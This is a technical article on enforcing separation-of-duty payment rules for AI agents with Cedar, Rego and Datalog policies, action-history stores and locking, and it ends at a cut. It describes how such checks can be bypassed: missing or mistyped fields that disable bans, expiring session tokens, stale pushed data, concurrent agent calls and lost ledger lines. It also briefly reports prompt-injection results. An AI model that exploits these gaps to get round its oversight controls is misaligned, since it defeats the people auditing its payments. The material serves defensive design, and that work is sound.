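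Can-do checks miss conflicts when the rule library is incomplete or badly configured. In SAP's *Blank field value for Ruleset function FI12 affecting the risk result*, an empty field in one function kept risks out of the report. A runtime check can fail in the same way if a tool is missing from the lookup table, but it also depends on links between records. In *How to create an AFC transaction control Create and Approve Payments*, a post on Oracle's user forum, a customer wants to find people who approved payments they had created. The payments and approvals are in separate sets of records, and the only link the customer can see is a request name in the title of an approval task. A can-do check would not need that link because it uses only permissions.

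SAP advises that over-reporting is much better than under-reporting, which is sensible for a report, where a false alarm only takes up some of a reviewer's time. At runtime, a false alarm stops a genuine payment, and staff who see many of them will ask for broad exceptions or pay bills outside the agent system. When the engine cannot determine whether two records belong together, it should hold the payment for a person to check. The can-do report is still worth running alongside the engine because it can show that Dana has a second route to the payment system before she or an agent uses that route.

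## Writing the rules in Cedar, Rego and Datalog

Before an engine can apply R1 to INV-7, someone has to write the rule in a language the engine can run. AgentCore uses Cedar, and Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine, uses Rego. Datalog is an older language for deriving facts from other facts. It influenced Rego, and some agent monitors, including FORGE, use it. The three languages differ in how they treat a missing fact and in how much of the action history a rule can search by itself.

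### R1 in Cedar

A Cedar request has the same four fields as A2's request to AgentCore: principal, action, resource and context. AgentCore always makes the gateway the resource, but a company that runs Cedar itself can make the invoice the resource, as the rules below do. The rules also assume that Dana is the principal when A2 acts for her.

```text
permit (
  principal in Group::"accounts_payable",
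  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
);

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has entered_by &&
  resource.entered_by != principal
};
```

The first rule lets anyone in the accounts payable group release payments. The second rule is R1. The lines in round brackets apply it to every person and every invoice, but only for `release_payment`. The `unless` block lifts the ban when both of its conditions, joined by `&&` ("and"), are true. The first line requires the invoice record to include who entered the invoice, and the last line requires that person to be different from the one asking to release the payment.

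According to Cedar's guide, the engine evaluates each rule to true, false or an error, and allows a call only if at least one `permit` rule is true and no `forbid` rule is. The order of the rules doesn't matter. When A2 tries to pay INV-7 for Dana, both rules are true, so the engine denies the call. When B1 tries for Omar, only the `permit` rule is true, so R1 does not block the call.

The engine skips any rule that produces an error. This makes the most obvious way of writing R1 unsafe:

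```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"release_payment", resource)
when { resource.entered_by == principal };
```

If the invoice record has no `entered_by` field, this rule produces an error, so the engine skips it and the `permit` rule allows Dana's payment. The longer version checks for the field first and denies the payment if it is missing.

Cedar's designers considered denying every request when a rule fails to evaluate. They decided against it because one faulty new rule could then shut down an application with a hundred working rules. The engine lists failed rules alongside its decision, so the enforcement point can still refuse the call when a rule has failed, which is the better choice for payments.

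Mixing up data types can disable a rule without causing an error in the engine's reply. In Cedar, the text `"dana"` and the user `User::"dana"` are never equal. If the invoice database supplied `entered_by` as text, the last line of R1 would be true for everyone, including Dana, and the ban would never apply. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against a description of the data, rejects such a comparison, but according to Cedar's guide, running it is optional.

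### R1 in Rego

OPA receives each request as a JSON document called `input` and keeps other facts in a document called `data`. A Rego rule is a query over these documents. Here `data` holds the payment staff and the action history, with the responsible person already recorded for each event:

```text
package payments

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "release_payment"
    input.person in data.payment_staff
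    count(enterers) > 0
    not input.person in enterers
}

enterers contains event.person if {
    some event in data.history
    event.tool == "enter_invoice"
    event.invoice == input.invoice_id
}
```

The `package` line names the group of rules, and the `default` line makes the answer false unless a rule makes it true. All four lines inside `allow` must hold. The call must be a payment, the person must belong to the payment staff, the history must show that someone entered the invoice, and that person must not be the one making the request. The last rule builds the set `enterers` from everyone in the history who entered this invoice.

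Rego has no built-in `permit` or `forbid`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, several rules with the same name act as alternatives, so `allow` is true if any of them succeeds. If a colleague later adds a rule that allows every call by the finance director, the director can enter an invoice and pay it. To get Cedar's behaviour, the policy author can put all bans in a separate set called `deny` and let a call through only if that set is empty.

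A missing fact makes a Rego expression undefined, which usually has the same effect as false. In an `allow` rule this leads to a refusal, but in a `deny` rule it removes the ban, much as Cedar's engine skips a faulty `forbid`. Errors in built-in functions also produce undefined values by default, so a badly formatted date could switch off R2. OPA's strict mode stops the evaluation instead.

Rego's way of searching lists can also mislead an author. Suppose Dana entered INV-7 and Omar later re-entered it with a correction, so that both names are in `enterers`. An author might replace the last line of `allow` with a search for some enterer who is not the person asking:

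```text
some person in enterers
person != input.person
```

For Dana, this search finds Omar and succeeds. Open Policy Agent lists this as a common mistake. The keyword `every` fixes it by checking all the names, but it also succeeds on an empty list, so the rule would still need the `count` line to refuse a payment when the history is missing.

### R1 in Datalog

A Datalog program consists of facts and rules. The facts for Thursday's payment are:

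```text
acts_for("A1", "dana").
acts_for("A2", "dana").
may_pay("dana").
entered("A1", "INV-7").
request("A2", "INV-7").
```

The rules derive further facts from these. In the common notation below, capital letters stand for variables, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", `!` means "not", and an underscore means "anyone".

```text
entered_for(P, I) :- entered(A, I), acts_for(A, P).

conflict(A, I) :- request(A, I), acts_for(A, P),
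                  entered_for(P, I).

allow(A, I) :- request(A, I), acts_for(A, P), may_pay(P),
               entered_for(_, I), !conflict(A, I).
```

Under the first rule, a person counts as having entered an invoice if an agent acting for them entered it. Under the second, there is a conflict when an agent asks to pay an invoice entered by the person it acts for. The third allows the payment if the agent acts for someone who may pay, there is a record of who entered the invoice, and there is no conflict.

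The engine applies the rules until they produce no new facts. This process always ends because basic Datalog rules can only combine names that already appear in the facts. Here, the engine first derives that Dana entered INV-7, then that A2 has a conflict. It does not derive `allow("A2", "INV-7")`, so the enforcement point refuses the call.

Basic Datalog has no "not". Most practical versions add a restricted form of it, which requires the engine to derive all conflicts before it checks that one is absent. Absence means only that the engine could not derive the fact, so the `allow` rule also requires `acts_for(A, P)`. If the rule lacked both that condition and `may_pay(P)`, an agent missing from the register would have no conflicts and could pay every recorded invoice.

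### Which rule forms each language can express

R1 is one of the easier separation-of-duty rules to write. The table compares it with other forms. "Direct" means a rule can use the stored records and action history as they are. "Precomputed" means another program has to summarize them first and pass in the result. Datalog has many dialects and no single standard, so the Datalog column lists any feature needed beyond basic Datalog with negation.

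| Rule form | Cedar | Rego | Datalog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden pair on one object (R1) | Direct, if the object's record names the earlier person | Direct | Direct |
| Forbidden pair in one session | Precomputed: the set of functions used in the session | Direct | Direct |
| Time window (R2) | Precomputed: the date of the person's last conflicting action | Direct | Direct with arithmetic, otherwise precomputed |
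| At least k distinct approvers | Direct for one approver, precomputed count for more | Direct | Direct with an inequality test |
| Chain of delegation | Direct, if stored as a hierarchy | Direct, through a built-in function | Direct |
| A review that must happen later | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |

Most of the precomputed entries are in Cedar's column because Cedar has no loops and cannot search a list by one field. Its `contains` test requires an exact match. A rule could check whether the history contains the record "Dana, edit_vendor, V-12", but once each record also has a date, the rule would have to include that date to find the match.

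Cedar's *Add basic all? and any? operators* (2023) proposed operators that test whether all or any members of a set meet a condition. The project accepted the proposal in November 2023 but rejected it in May 2024 because they would have made rules too hard for Cedar's solver-based tools to analyse. Even the basic version would not have searched records by field.

For R2, then, another program has to find the last time Dana edited V-12. Cedar can do the rest, since Cedar has data types for dates and durations:

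```text
context.last_vendor_edit.offset(duration("30d")) > context.now
```

This is true if Dana's last edit was less than 30 days ago. If she has never edited V-12, the program should send a date far in the past instead of leaving the field out. A missing field then always means the lookup failed, so the rule can refuse the payment. In Rego, a rule can itself go through the history and subtract each event's time from the current time.

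Cedar has no operator that counts the members of a set, but R3 needs only one independent approver, and Cedar can test for that:

```text
![principal, resource.entered_by].containsAll(resource.approvers)
```

The brackets hold the person releasing the payment and the person who entered the invoice. `containsAll` is true if every approver is one of these two, and `!` reverses the result, so the test passes only if at least one approver is someone else. An empty list of approvers correctly fails. To apply all of R3, the author would add to the brackets anyone else who took part earlier, such as a person who edited the vendor record.

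A rule that requires two independent approvers needs a count. Rego has a `count` function, but it must run on a set. If Omar approves twice, `count` returns 2 for an array of approvals, but the correct answer, 1, for a set, which keeps only one copy of his name. Datalog doesn't need to count when the number of approvers is fixed. For two, the rule requires approvals by A and B on the same invoice, where A and B differ.

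The delegation row matters when agents start other agents. Suppose A1 starts a helper, A3, which then proposes to pay INV-7 under its own name. Datalog can follow this chain with a rule that refers to itself: an agent acts for a person if whoever started the agent acts for that person.

*rego_recursion_error*, from Styra, the company that created Open Policy Agent (OPA), explains that Rego rejects recursive rules because policy evaluation must be certain to end. OPA instead provides the function `graph.reachable`, which follows links to any depth and which OPA describes as a replacement for a common class of recursive rules. Styra cautions that the function is not the best choice for large sets of relationships.

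Cedar's `in` operator also follows parent links. If the data lists A1 as A3's parent and Dana as A1's parent, then `principal in resource.entered_by` is true when A3 tries to pay an invoice that Dana entered. If the application does not send these links, the test is false, so a `forbid` rule that relies on it will not apply, and the engine will not report an error.

### Why no rule can guarantee a later review

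The last row of the table follows from Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). Schneider studied monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a policy. Such a monitor knows only what has happened so far. It can therefore enforce a policy only if every violation becomes definite at some particular step. Let σ be a sequence of steps and σ[..i] its first i steps. The policy P must satisfy:

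if σ violates P, then for some i, every continuation of σ[..i] also violates P.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, and R1 is one. If Dana enters INV-7 and then tries to release the payment, the monitor can block the release. If the release went through, it would break the rule, and no later event could undo the violation.

A monitor can never detect a violation of the policy "Someone eventually reviews every payment", because the review could always still happen later. Adding a deadline lets the monitor detect a missed review but not prevent it. If the director has seven days to review a payment, the engine can detect on the eighth day that the review is late, but by then the money has gone, and the engine still can't make the director do the review.

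The department can instead require that someone review each payment before it is released. An agent breaks this rule at the moment it tries to release an unreviewed payment, so the engine can refuse the call and guarantee that no such payment goes out. However, the engine cannot guarantee that every legitimate payment goes out, because if nobody reviews INV-7, V-12 does not get paid.

The exception for Dana's small branch is a compromise. The engine cannot make the director do the weekly review, but it refuses further payments when the review is late, which limits how much money the branch can pay out without review.

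### Combinations of tools in ToolGuardian

R1 blocks a combination of calls that would be harmless separately. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) also uses rules about combinations, to stop agents from leaking data. The rules are written in answer-set programming, a relative of Datalog in which a solver looks for consistent sets of conclusions. A program can have several such sets, or none, but the rules printed in the case study look simple enough to have exactly one, so a Datalog engine with "not" should reach the same result.

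In the case study, an agent reads database records with one tool and then updates a GitHub project with another. Both tools are harmless and the task permits each call. But a rule blocks the workflow if one call reads sensitive data, a later call sends an update to an outside service, and no exception permits the transfer.

R1 fits the same pattern with two added conditions. In this adaptation, `I` is the earlier call and `J` the later one:

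```text
block(J) :- before(I, J),
            function(I, enter_invoice), function(J, release_payment),
            invoice(I, N), invoice(J, N),
            person(I, P), person(J, P).
```

The repeated `N` means both calls must concern the same invoice, and the repeated `P` means the same person must be responsible for both. Without the repeated `P`, the rule would stop Omar from paying an invoice that Dana had entered. ToolGuardian also checks for combinations within one workflow, whereas for R1 `before` has to cover the whole action history.

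Ravindran and Deochake tested three versions of their policy on 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with a longer workflow. One version used answer-set rules, one was ordinary Python code, and one gave the facts and the policy to a language model, gpt-oss-120b. All three classified every scenario correctly. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how each version would perform on new cases.

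Ravindran and Deochake then weakened two of the versions. Without its rules about combinations, the Python version got 16 of 20 scenarios right, allowing four forbidden ones. When its prompt no longer spelled out the rules, the language model got 15 right, blocking four permitted scenarios and allowing one forbidden one. These results are a good reason to write down forbidden combinations explicitly. They don't show that answer-set programming is better than Python, because the full versions tied and the answer-set version was not weakened. Ravindran and Deochake argue for answer-set programming because its rules give repeatable decisions that people can audit. They add that a repeatable decision can still be wrong if the rule is wrong.

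### Generating rules from plain language

The people who know the payment rules often can't write Cedar, so AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that a language model writes the Cedar rule, and a validator checks that it refers only to real tools and arguments. A second program then converts the rule into a mathematical formula and checks it for logical faults. If either check finds a problem, the result guides a correction.

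AWS gives examples of faults that the second check can find. In one rule, the author wrote "and" instead of "or", so the rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, which is impossible. Another rule permits a discount if the quantity is at least 100 or below 100, which covers every order. When an administrator attaches rules to a gateway, AWS also checks the whole set for conflicts, such as a `forbid` rule that cancels out a `permit` rule. AWS says these checks significantly improve accuracy but does not publish error rates.

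The checks cannot tell whether a rule means what the administrator meant. Suppose a model translated R3 like this:

```text
forbid (principal, action == Action::"release_payment", resource)
when { resource.amount > 10000 }
unless {
  resource has approved_by &&
  resource.approved_by != principal
};
```

If these fields exist in the company's data, the rule is valid and free of contradictions, and it blocks some payments but not others. But the model translated "a second person" as anyone except the person releasing the payment. Dana could enter INV-7, approve it herself and leave Omar to release it. R3 forbids this because Dana took an earlier part. A translation of R2 that left out "nor the reverse" could also pass both checks.

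The model may also lack information that the administrator takes for granted. AWS notes that if a rule depends on custom claims in the caller's token, the administrator has to describe them in the prompt. A request to "compare staff numbers" is of little use unless the prompt also identifies the claim that contains the staff number.

Changes to existing rules need the same care. AWS shows an edit that adds a condition to the `unless` block of a `permit` rule. This narrows the exception, so the rule permits more, even though the edit looks stricter. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule blocked, now goes through. In a `forbid` rule, the same kind of edit blocks more. AWS's comparison tool reports whether a new version is more permissive than the old one, so the finance department could use it to catch an edit that loosens a rule it was meant to tighten.

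To catch misunderstandings, the department can write test cases from the English rule before anyone generates the code. For R3, one case should have Dana enter and approve INV-7 and Omar release it, and expect a refusal. The translation above fails that test. Someone other than the prompt's author should choose the cases, because an author who reads "a second person" too loosely will probably repeat the mistake in the tests.

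## Supplying action history and keeping it correct under concurrent calls

R1 can pass every test case and still let Dana pay INV-7 if the record of who entered the invoice is missing, late or wrong. Cedar and OPA normally work as stateless engines, which store nothing between requests and evaluate each request using only the rules and data supplied to them. Another component must keep the action history, supply it for each decision and add each new action before the next decision needs it.

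### Where the history can come from

A paper payment form collects signatures, so whoever handles it can see who has already signed. Sandhu observed that computer systems usually keep a record's history in an audit trail separate from the record itself. Sandhu's 1988 transaction control expressions put the relevant history back into the record. This is practical for vouchers and invoices because each goes through about a dozen steps at most. An `entered_by` field on INV-7 is the simplest version of the idea, and it supplies nearly everything R1 requires.

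A vendor record is harder because it can stay in use for decades and collect any number of edits. Sandhu allowed changes to such long-lived records only as a side effect of a step on a short-lived one. The finance department could do the same by requiring a change form for every edit to V-12, with the names of the people who prepared and approved the change. Each form would have its own short history, but R2 would still need to search the forms because it compares an edit with a payment made up to 30 days earlier or later.

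The history stored on a record is only as reliable as the controls on who can change it. Sandhu wanted to allow one kind of change. If a supervisor has prepared a voucher and no other supervisor is free to approve it, a clerk can take the supervisor's place as the recorded preparer, and the supervisor may then approve it. Under R1, the same feature would let Dana enter INV-7, ask Omar to put his name on the entry in place of hers, and then pay it. This does little harm if Omar really checks the invoice, but if he just clicks a button, Dana has controlled both steps. It is safer to add Omar's name and keep Dana's, so that R1 compares the payer with both.

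The calling program can also put a summary of the history in the request, such as the `last_vendor_edit` date in the Cedar version of R2. AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* calls this the "overload input approach" and notes that it needs no extra configuration if all the facts fit in the request or in a signed token. As with `entered_by`, the enforcement point should supply the summary, not the agent. A signature stops the agent from altering a summary but does not keep it up to date. If a token issued at 9:00 states that Dana has not edited V-12, its signature is still valid after she edits V-12 at 9:05.

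OPA can instead download data in advance, in packages called bundles. Open Policy Agent's *External Data* explains that the delays add up. If the bundle server copies the source data every 5 minutes and OPA fetches a new bundle every 2 minutes, the engine's data can be 7 minutes old. Suppose A1, acting for Dana, changes V-12's bank account at 10:00, and A2 asks to pay V-12 at 10:05. The engine may still have the old data, and R2 then finds no edit and allows the payment. OPA also keeps the whole data set in memory. Open Policy Agent recommends bundles for static, medium-sized data, and the list of payment staff fits that description much better than the action history does.

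Querying the history at decision time avoids most of this delay. The enforcement point or the engine queries the history store for Dana's actions on V-12 and receives only the matching entries. The query has to go to the main database because the read-only copies that many companies use to spread the load can return slightly out-of-date data, as Bui, Stoller and Sharma warn in *Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies*.

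A monitor can also keep its own compact state and update it after each action. *A Scalable History-based Policy Engine*, by Gama, Ribeiro and Ferreira, gives an example close to R1, in which an employee may not both issue a voucher and approve its payment. In 2004, Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* made updates part of the access-control model itself. They called this mutability, meaning that using a resource can change the attributes on which later decisions depend.

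For R2, the state can be very small. The monitor needs only the latest edit and the latest payment for each person and vendor:

```text
(dana, V-12):  last_edit = 28 September 2026,  last_payment = none
```

Only the latest edit matters, because if it is more than 30 days old, all the earlier ones are too. But compact state omits details that may be needed later. If the latest edit turns out never to have taken effect, the date of the one before it is gone. If the department adds a rule against editing a vendor and entering its invoices, the monitor has no record of who entered which invoices. The department should therefore also keep the full history and rebuild the compact state from it when needed.

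| Delivery | Freshness | Size | Who could falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field on the invoice | Current, if read from the main database | A few names per invoice | Anyone who can write to invoice records |
| Summary in the request | Current when prepared, then out of date | One or two dates | Whoever controls the program that prepares it |
| Data pushed to the engine | Up to 7 minutes old in OPA's example | The whole data set, in memory | Whoever controls the source or the copying |
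| Query at decision time | Current, if sent to the main database | The matching entries | Anyone who can write to the history store |
| Monitor with compact state | Current for the calls it handles | Two dates per person and vendor | Anyone who can write to its state or get around it |

Bypassing the monitor may be the easiest of these, so the vendor application has to report every change, including those made through web forms, to the same history.

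For the example department, the best choice is probably to use `entered_by` on the invoice for R1 and a query at decision time for R2, and to block the agents from writing to either store.

### AgentCap's session history

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) treat the permissions an agent currently holds as its history. Before each tool call, AgentCap's policy engine decides whether to issue a capability token, which is a signed permission for one action on one resource. The token is tied to an agent and a session, and it has an expiry time and a maximum number of calls. A gateway verifies the token before forwarding the call. In the sample banking policy, a token for `send_money` lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

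Two of the conditions for issuing a token depend on earlier calls. The agent must already hold a valid token, in the same session, for every prerequisite. `send_money`, for example, requires `get_balance`. The new token also must not complete a forbidden combination with capabilities that the agent already holds in that session. An attempt at R1 in AgentCap's policy language would put `enter_invoice` and `release_payment` in separate groups and then forbid the pair:

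```text
deny_combination enter_and_pay {
  invoice_entry + payment_release
}
```

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the combination check in one controlled scenario, and AgentCap blocked both prohibited combinations. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the check would fail. Their larger tests covered prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, AgentCap cut the attackers' success rate with GPT-5.4 from 33.23 percent to zero. None of these attacks involved an employee dividing a fraud between two agents.

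AgentCap also includes a program that checks the rules before deployment. In a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, it found that no agent could use `delete_customer` because its prerequisites conflicted with a forbidden combination. The finance department could make the same mistake if it required an agent to open a vendor record for editing before paying the vendor, since R2 forbids combining the two.

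Within one session, the `enter_and_pay` rule is stricter than R1. It names groups of tools rather than invoices, so it would stop Dana from entering one invoice and paying a different one. The rule is weaker than R1 across sessions, where it has no effect. If A1 enters INV-7 in one session and A2 asks to pay it in another, A2's session contains no token for invoice entry, so AgentCap finds no forbidden combination.

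Prerequisites count only while their tokens are valid. If forbidden combinations work the same way, an agent could get around the separation-of-duty check even within a single session by entering an invoice, waiting 30 seconds for the token to expire and then paying it.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tie tokens to sessions, and in their tests AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Although a permission should end with its session, the record that Dana entered INV-7 must be kept after the session ends.

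### Keys and time windows

Whether Thursday's lookup for A2 finds A1's entry from Monday depends on the key under which the store filed it:

| History filed under | Key of Monday's entry | Key in Thursday's lookup | Conflict found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | A1's session | A2's session | No |
| Agent | A1 | A2 | No |
| Person | Dana | Dana | Yes |
| Person and invoice | Dana, INV-7 | Dana, INV-7 | Yes |

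R1 can use the person and the invoice as its key, and R2 can use the person and the vendor. If someone merges two vendor records, the surviving record has to keep the history of both. Otherwise Dana's edit to the old record would not count against a payment made under the surviving one.

Each entry should name the person responsible for the agent at the time of the action. Suppose A1 enters INV-7 while assigned to Dana, and an administrator reassigns A1 to Omar on Wednesday. If the entry contains only "A1 entered INV-7" and the engine looks up A1 in Thursday's register, Omar appears to have entered the invoice. The engine would then let Dana pay it and refuse Omar. The entry should also contain the agent's name, because an auditor may later discover that the register was wrong and need to work out who was really behind the calls.

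Unlike R2, R1 has no time limit, so the names of everyone who entered an invoice must stay available until nobody can pay or reopen it. All dates should come from the history store's clock. If the enforcement point used a date supplied by the agent, A2 could send a false date to make it appear that the 30 days were over.

### Two calls at the same time

Even a complete and current history can lead to a wrong decision when two calls arrive together. Suppose this time that Omar entered INV-7 and a third colleague approved it, so R1 and R3 allow Dana to release the payment. Dana has neither edited V-12 nor paid it in the past 30 days.

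1. A1 proposes `edit_vendor` for V-12, with a new bank account. The enforcement point reads the history and finds no payment to V-12 by Dana.
2. A2 proposes `release_payment` for INV-7. The enforcement point reads the history and finds no edit of V-12 by Dana.
3. The engine allows the edit.
4. The engine allows the payment.
5. The vendor tool changes the bank account, and the enforcement point records the edit.
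6. The payment tool sends 48,000 euros to the new account, and the enforcement point records the payment.

The history now shows that Dana broke R2, although each decision was correct for the history that the enforcement point had read. The same error would occur with a single engine, because it arises in the time between reading the history and recording the action. Pushed data makes that time much longer. With OPA's 7-minute delay, the two calls could be minutes apart and still both be allowed.

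The problem is well known in access control. Decat, Lagaisse and Joosen warn that people can use concurrent requests to get incorrect decisions from history-based policies and gain access they should not have. Bui and colleagues describe the problem for a Chinese wall policy, which forbids a consultant who has read one company's documents from reading a competitor's. A "devious user" asks one server for company A's documents and another for company B's at the same moment. Both servers check the same empty history, so both grant the request.

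The standard requirement is serializability, which means the result must be the same as if the system had handled the requests one at a time, in some order. No order allows both A1's edit and the payment, because the engine would have refused whichever came second.

A person could try the same trick with two browser windows, but it would be hard to time. Two agents can send their calls within milliseconds of each other and try again with another vendor if one call fails. The calls can also overlap without bad intent, if Dana asks one agent to update supplier records while the other processes the week's bills.

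### Checking and reserving in one step

*Implementing Transaction Control Expressions by Checking for Absence of Access Rights* (Ammann and Sandhu, 1992) splits each step on a voucher into a "begin" command and a "complete" command, and the system runs each command as an indivisible unit. A clerk can begin issuing a cheque only for an approved voucher that someone else prepared. The begin command removes the voucher's ready marker and records that this clerk is issuing the cheque. A second clerk who tries next finds no marker, so the company does not send two cheques for one voucher.

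Ammann and Sandhu's commands check that a right is absent, in this case the right showing that the clerk prepared the voucher. Ammann and Sandhu point out that most earlier access-control models could check only whether a right was present. Timing matters so much for separation of duty because of these checks for absence. A late record of an earlier approval makes the payment wait, but if the record of an earlier edit is late, R2 allows the payment.

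The voucher's steps happen in a fixed order, so checking for completed earlier steps is enough there. Under R2, an edit and a payment can both be in progress. The check therefore has to count actions that have begun as well as those that have finished:

```text
function authorize(call):
    person = resp(call.agent)
    vendor = the vendor that the call would edit or pay

    begin transaction
        lock the row for (person, vendor), creating it if missing
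        past = entries for (person, vendor) that are
               "reserved", "unknown", or "done" in the last 30 days
        if engine.decide(call, past) is not ALLOW:
            roll back and return DENY
        id = new identifier
        add entry (id, person, vendor, call, "reserved", now)
    commit
    return ALLOW with id

if any step fails or times out: return DENY
```

The engine stays stateless. The surrounding code holds the lock while the engine reads the history and decides, then saves the reservation before releasing the lock. In the example, A1's call takes the lock on (Dana, V-12), finds no payment in the history and reserves the edit. A2's call waits for the lock. When it gets the lock, the history contains the reserved edit, so the engine refuses the payment.

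The instruction to create a missing row is easy to overlook, but the race begins with an empty history, and a database cannot lock entries that don't exist yet. Putting the check and the new entry in a transaction may not prevent the race, because many databases by default let two transactions read the same old state and then add different entries. The code needs a row that both calls must lock, or the database must run the transactions in serializable mode.

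Some policy languages let the engine return the history update as an obligation along with the permission. Bui and colleagues mention this option for XACML, an older standard language for access rules. The enforcement point would have to fulfil that obligation before it releases the lock. If it waits until the tool has finished, the race condition returns.

`release_payment` should also lock and reserve the invoice. Otherwise, A2 and B1 could both pay INV-7, because R2 does not forbid two people from each paying the same invoice. All calls should take the locks in the same order, for example the invoice first and then the person and vendor, so that no two calls each hold a lock the other needs.

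Locks can become a bottleneck when many servers share the work. Bui and colleagues review two earlier designs in which the engine locks all relevant data before evaluating a request. They criticize both because the central database or lock manager limits how many requests the system can handle. Their own system, FACADE, avoids such locks by numbering requests and recording, for each stored value, the highest-numbered request that has read it. A request that tries to change a value must restart if a higher-numbered request has already read the old value.

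Suppose A1's edit is request 10, A2's payment is request 11, and the payment finishes first. The check for request 11 found no edit by Dana, so the payment was recorded. When request 10 tries to record the edit, FACADE detects that request 11 relied on the absence of an edit, so it restarts request 10 with a new number. This time the check finds the payment, and R2 denies the edit.

On three desktop computers, FACADE handled up to 344 requests a second, and one of 5,000 requests had to restart. When the same requests shared a fifth as many records, 16 had to restart. Few finance departments release hundreds of payments a second, so one database with row locks should be enough for R1 to R3, and it is much easier to get right.

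### Calls that fail, repeat or get no answer

After the engine allows a call, the tool may still fail. If the history treated every allowed call as a completed action, an edit that the vendor system rejected because of an invalid account number would stop Dana from paying V-12 for 30 days. If it left out every call that had not yet succeeded, the race would return. The enforcement point therefore has to update the reservation once it knows the result:

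```text
function run(call):
    id = authorize(call), or stop if it returns DENY
    result = tool(call, id)
    if the tool confirms success:           set entry id to "done"
    if the tool confirms nothing happened:  set entry id to "cancelled"
    otherwise:                              set entry id to "unknown"
```

The transaction in `authorize` ends before the tool runs, because a payment can take several seconds and holding a lock that long would delay other calls. The reservation protects R2 in the meantime. It can also make the engine refuse A2's payment unnecessarily, if A1's edit later fails. A2 can propose the payment again once the edit is marked as cancelled.

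A timeout belongs under "unknown", because the payment system may have sent the money and then failed to respond. `authorize` counts an unknown payment as a payment, so Dana cannot use a network fault to bypass R2 and edit V-12.

A crash can also leave it unclear whether a payment was made. The enforcement point may crash after saving the reservation but before calling the tool, or after the tool has sent the 48,000 euros but before marking the entry as done. The history contains the same "reserved" entry in both cases, so after a restart, a recovery program has to query the payment system to find out whether it carried out the call with that identifier. This works only if the payment system stores the identifier with each payment.

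The stored identifier also makes retries safe. If the enforcement point gets no answer, it can resend the call with the same identifier, and the payment system can return the first result instead of paying twice. The `id` in an MCP message is unsuitable because the client chooses it. The enforcement point should create its own identifier and tie it to the exact arguments, or A2 could reuse one issued for INV-7 to pay INV-8. If the model itself proposes the payment again, the call gets a new identifier and goes through the full check. The reservation on the invoice then stops a second payment.

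Reservations need a time limit, because one abandoned after a crash would otherwise block Dana and V-12 indefinitely. Deleting them automatically is dangerous, though. Suppose a reservation for Dana's payment lasts 5 minutes:

1. At 10:00, the enforcement point reserves the payment of INV-7 and sends the call, but a network fault delays it.
2. At 10:05, the reservation expires, and the history store deletes it.
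3. At 10:06, A1 proposes an edit of V-12's bank account. The history contains no payment, so the engine allows the edit.
4. At 10:07, the delayed call reaches the payment tool, which sends the money to the new account.

When the limit passes, the store should mark the reservation as unknown and start the recovery check. The payment tool should also refuse any call whose reservation is no longer active. Even then, the recovery program must not cancel a reservation while the call could still arrive. It should first have the payment system permanently reject that identifier, then cancel the reservation only after the system confirms the rejection.

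Most of these cases don't arise if the payment application and the action history share a database. The application can check the reservation, record the payment instruction and mark the entry as done in one transaction, so after a crash the database contains both changes or neither. This is another reason for the payment application to repeat the check.

A shared database doesn't help with a queued payment that picks up the account number only when the bank run starts. Such a payment should count as still in progress until then, and the 30 days should begin when the money leaves. According to *Concurrent History-based Usage Control Policies*, the usage control model handles long-running actions like this by enforcing a policy throughout an access and can interrupt the access once the policy no longer holds. For the queue, this would mean checking R2 again when the bank run starts and holding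 any payment to a vendor whose record the same person has since edited.

### Records lost while writing

All of this assumes that an entry, once written, stays in the history. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, a preprint, tested that assumption on a system that controls which commands an agent may run on a computer. It appends a line to a shared file, the ledger, for every decision and every execution. When Jing ran the test cases one after another, the ledger was complete. When several writers added lines at the same time, some of the lines disappeared:

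| Simultaneous writers | Records lost | Records lost after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0 |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0 |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0 |

The test also left 12 torn lines, which were only partly written. In Jing's repair, a writer locks the file, writes the whole record in a single operation, and makes the operating system save the data to disk before continuing. Jing then found no losses in five repetitions with each number of writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

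A lost line leaves a gap in an audit report that someone may notice later, but it can make R2 allow a payment immediately. If the missing line recorded that Dana edited V-12, the check finds no edit and allows her payment. If the losses were spread evenly, R2 would miss about one in ten of Dana's earlier edits with two writers and nearly one in three with eight. These rates come from a load test of one program on one Windows computer, and a finance department's agents would seldom write so often. But lines are lost when writes coincide, which can happen when two of Dana's agents are working at once.

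Slower writes matter little for payments, which rarely need an answer within milliseconds. A mature database already provides this protection, so the finance department has little reason to keep its history in a plain file.

Jing's file lock would not prevent the race between A1 and A2. It only covers writing a line to the ledger, so both agents' checks can still read the ledger before either agent has written its line. The lock has to cover the check and the reservation together, as in `authorize`.

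Reading the ledger can also fail silently. Jing found that the system skipped malformed lines without warning, so a torn record had the same effect as a missing one. Jing's remedy is a separate health check that counts these lines. Payments need a stricter rule. If the enforcement point cannot read a line, it should hold every payment that line might affect until someone has repaired the record. Numbering the entries in sequence would also reveal a missing line, because it would leave a gap in the numbers.

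## Relationship rules for delegated authority and conflicts of interest

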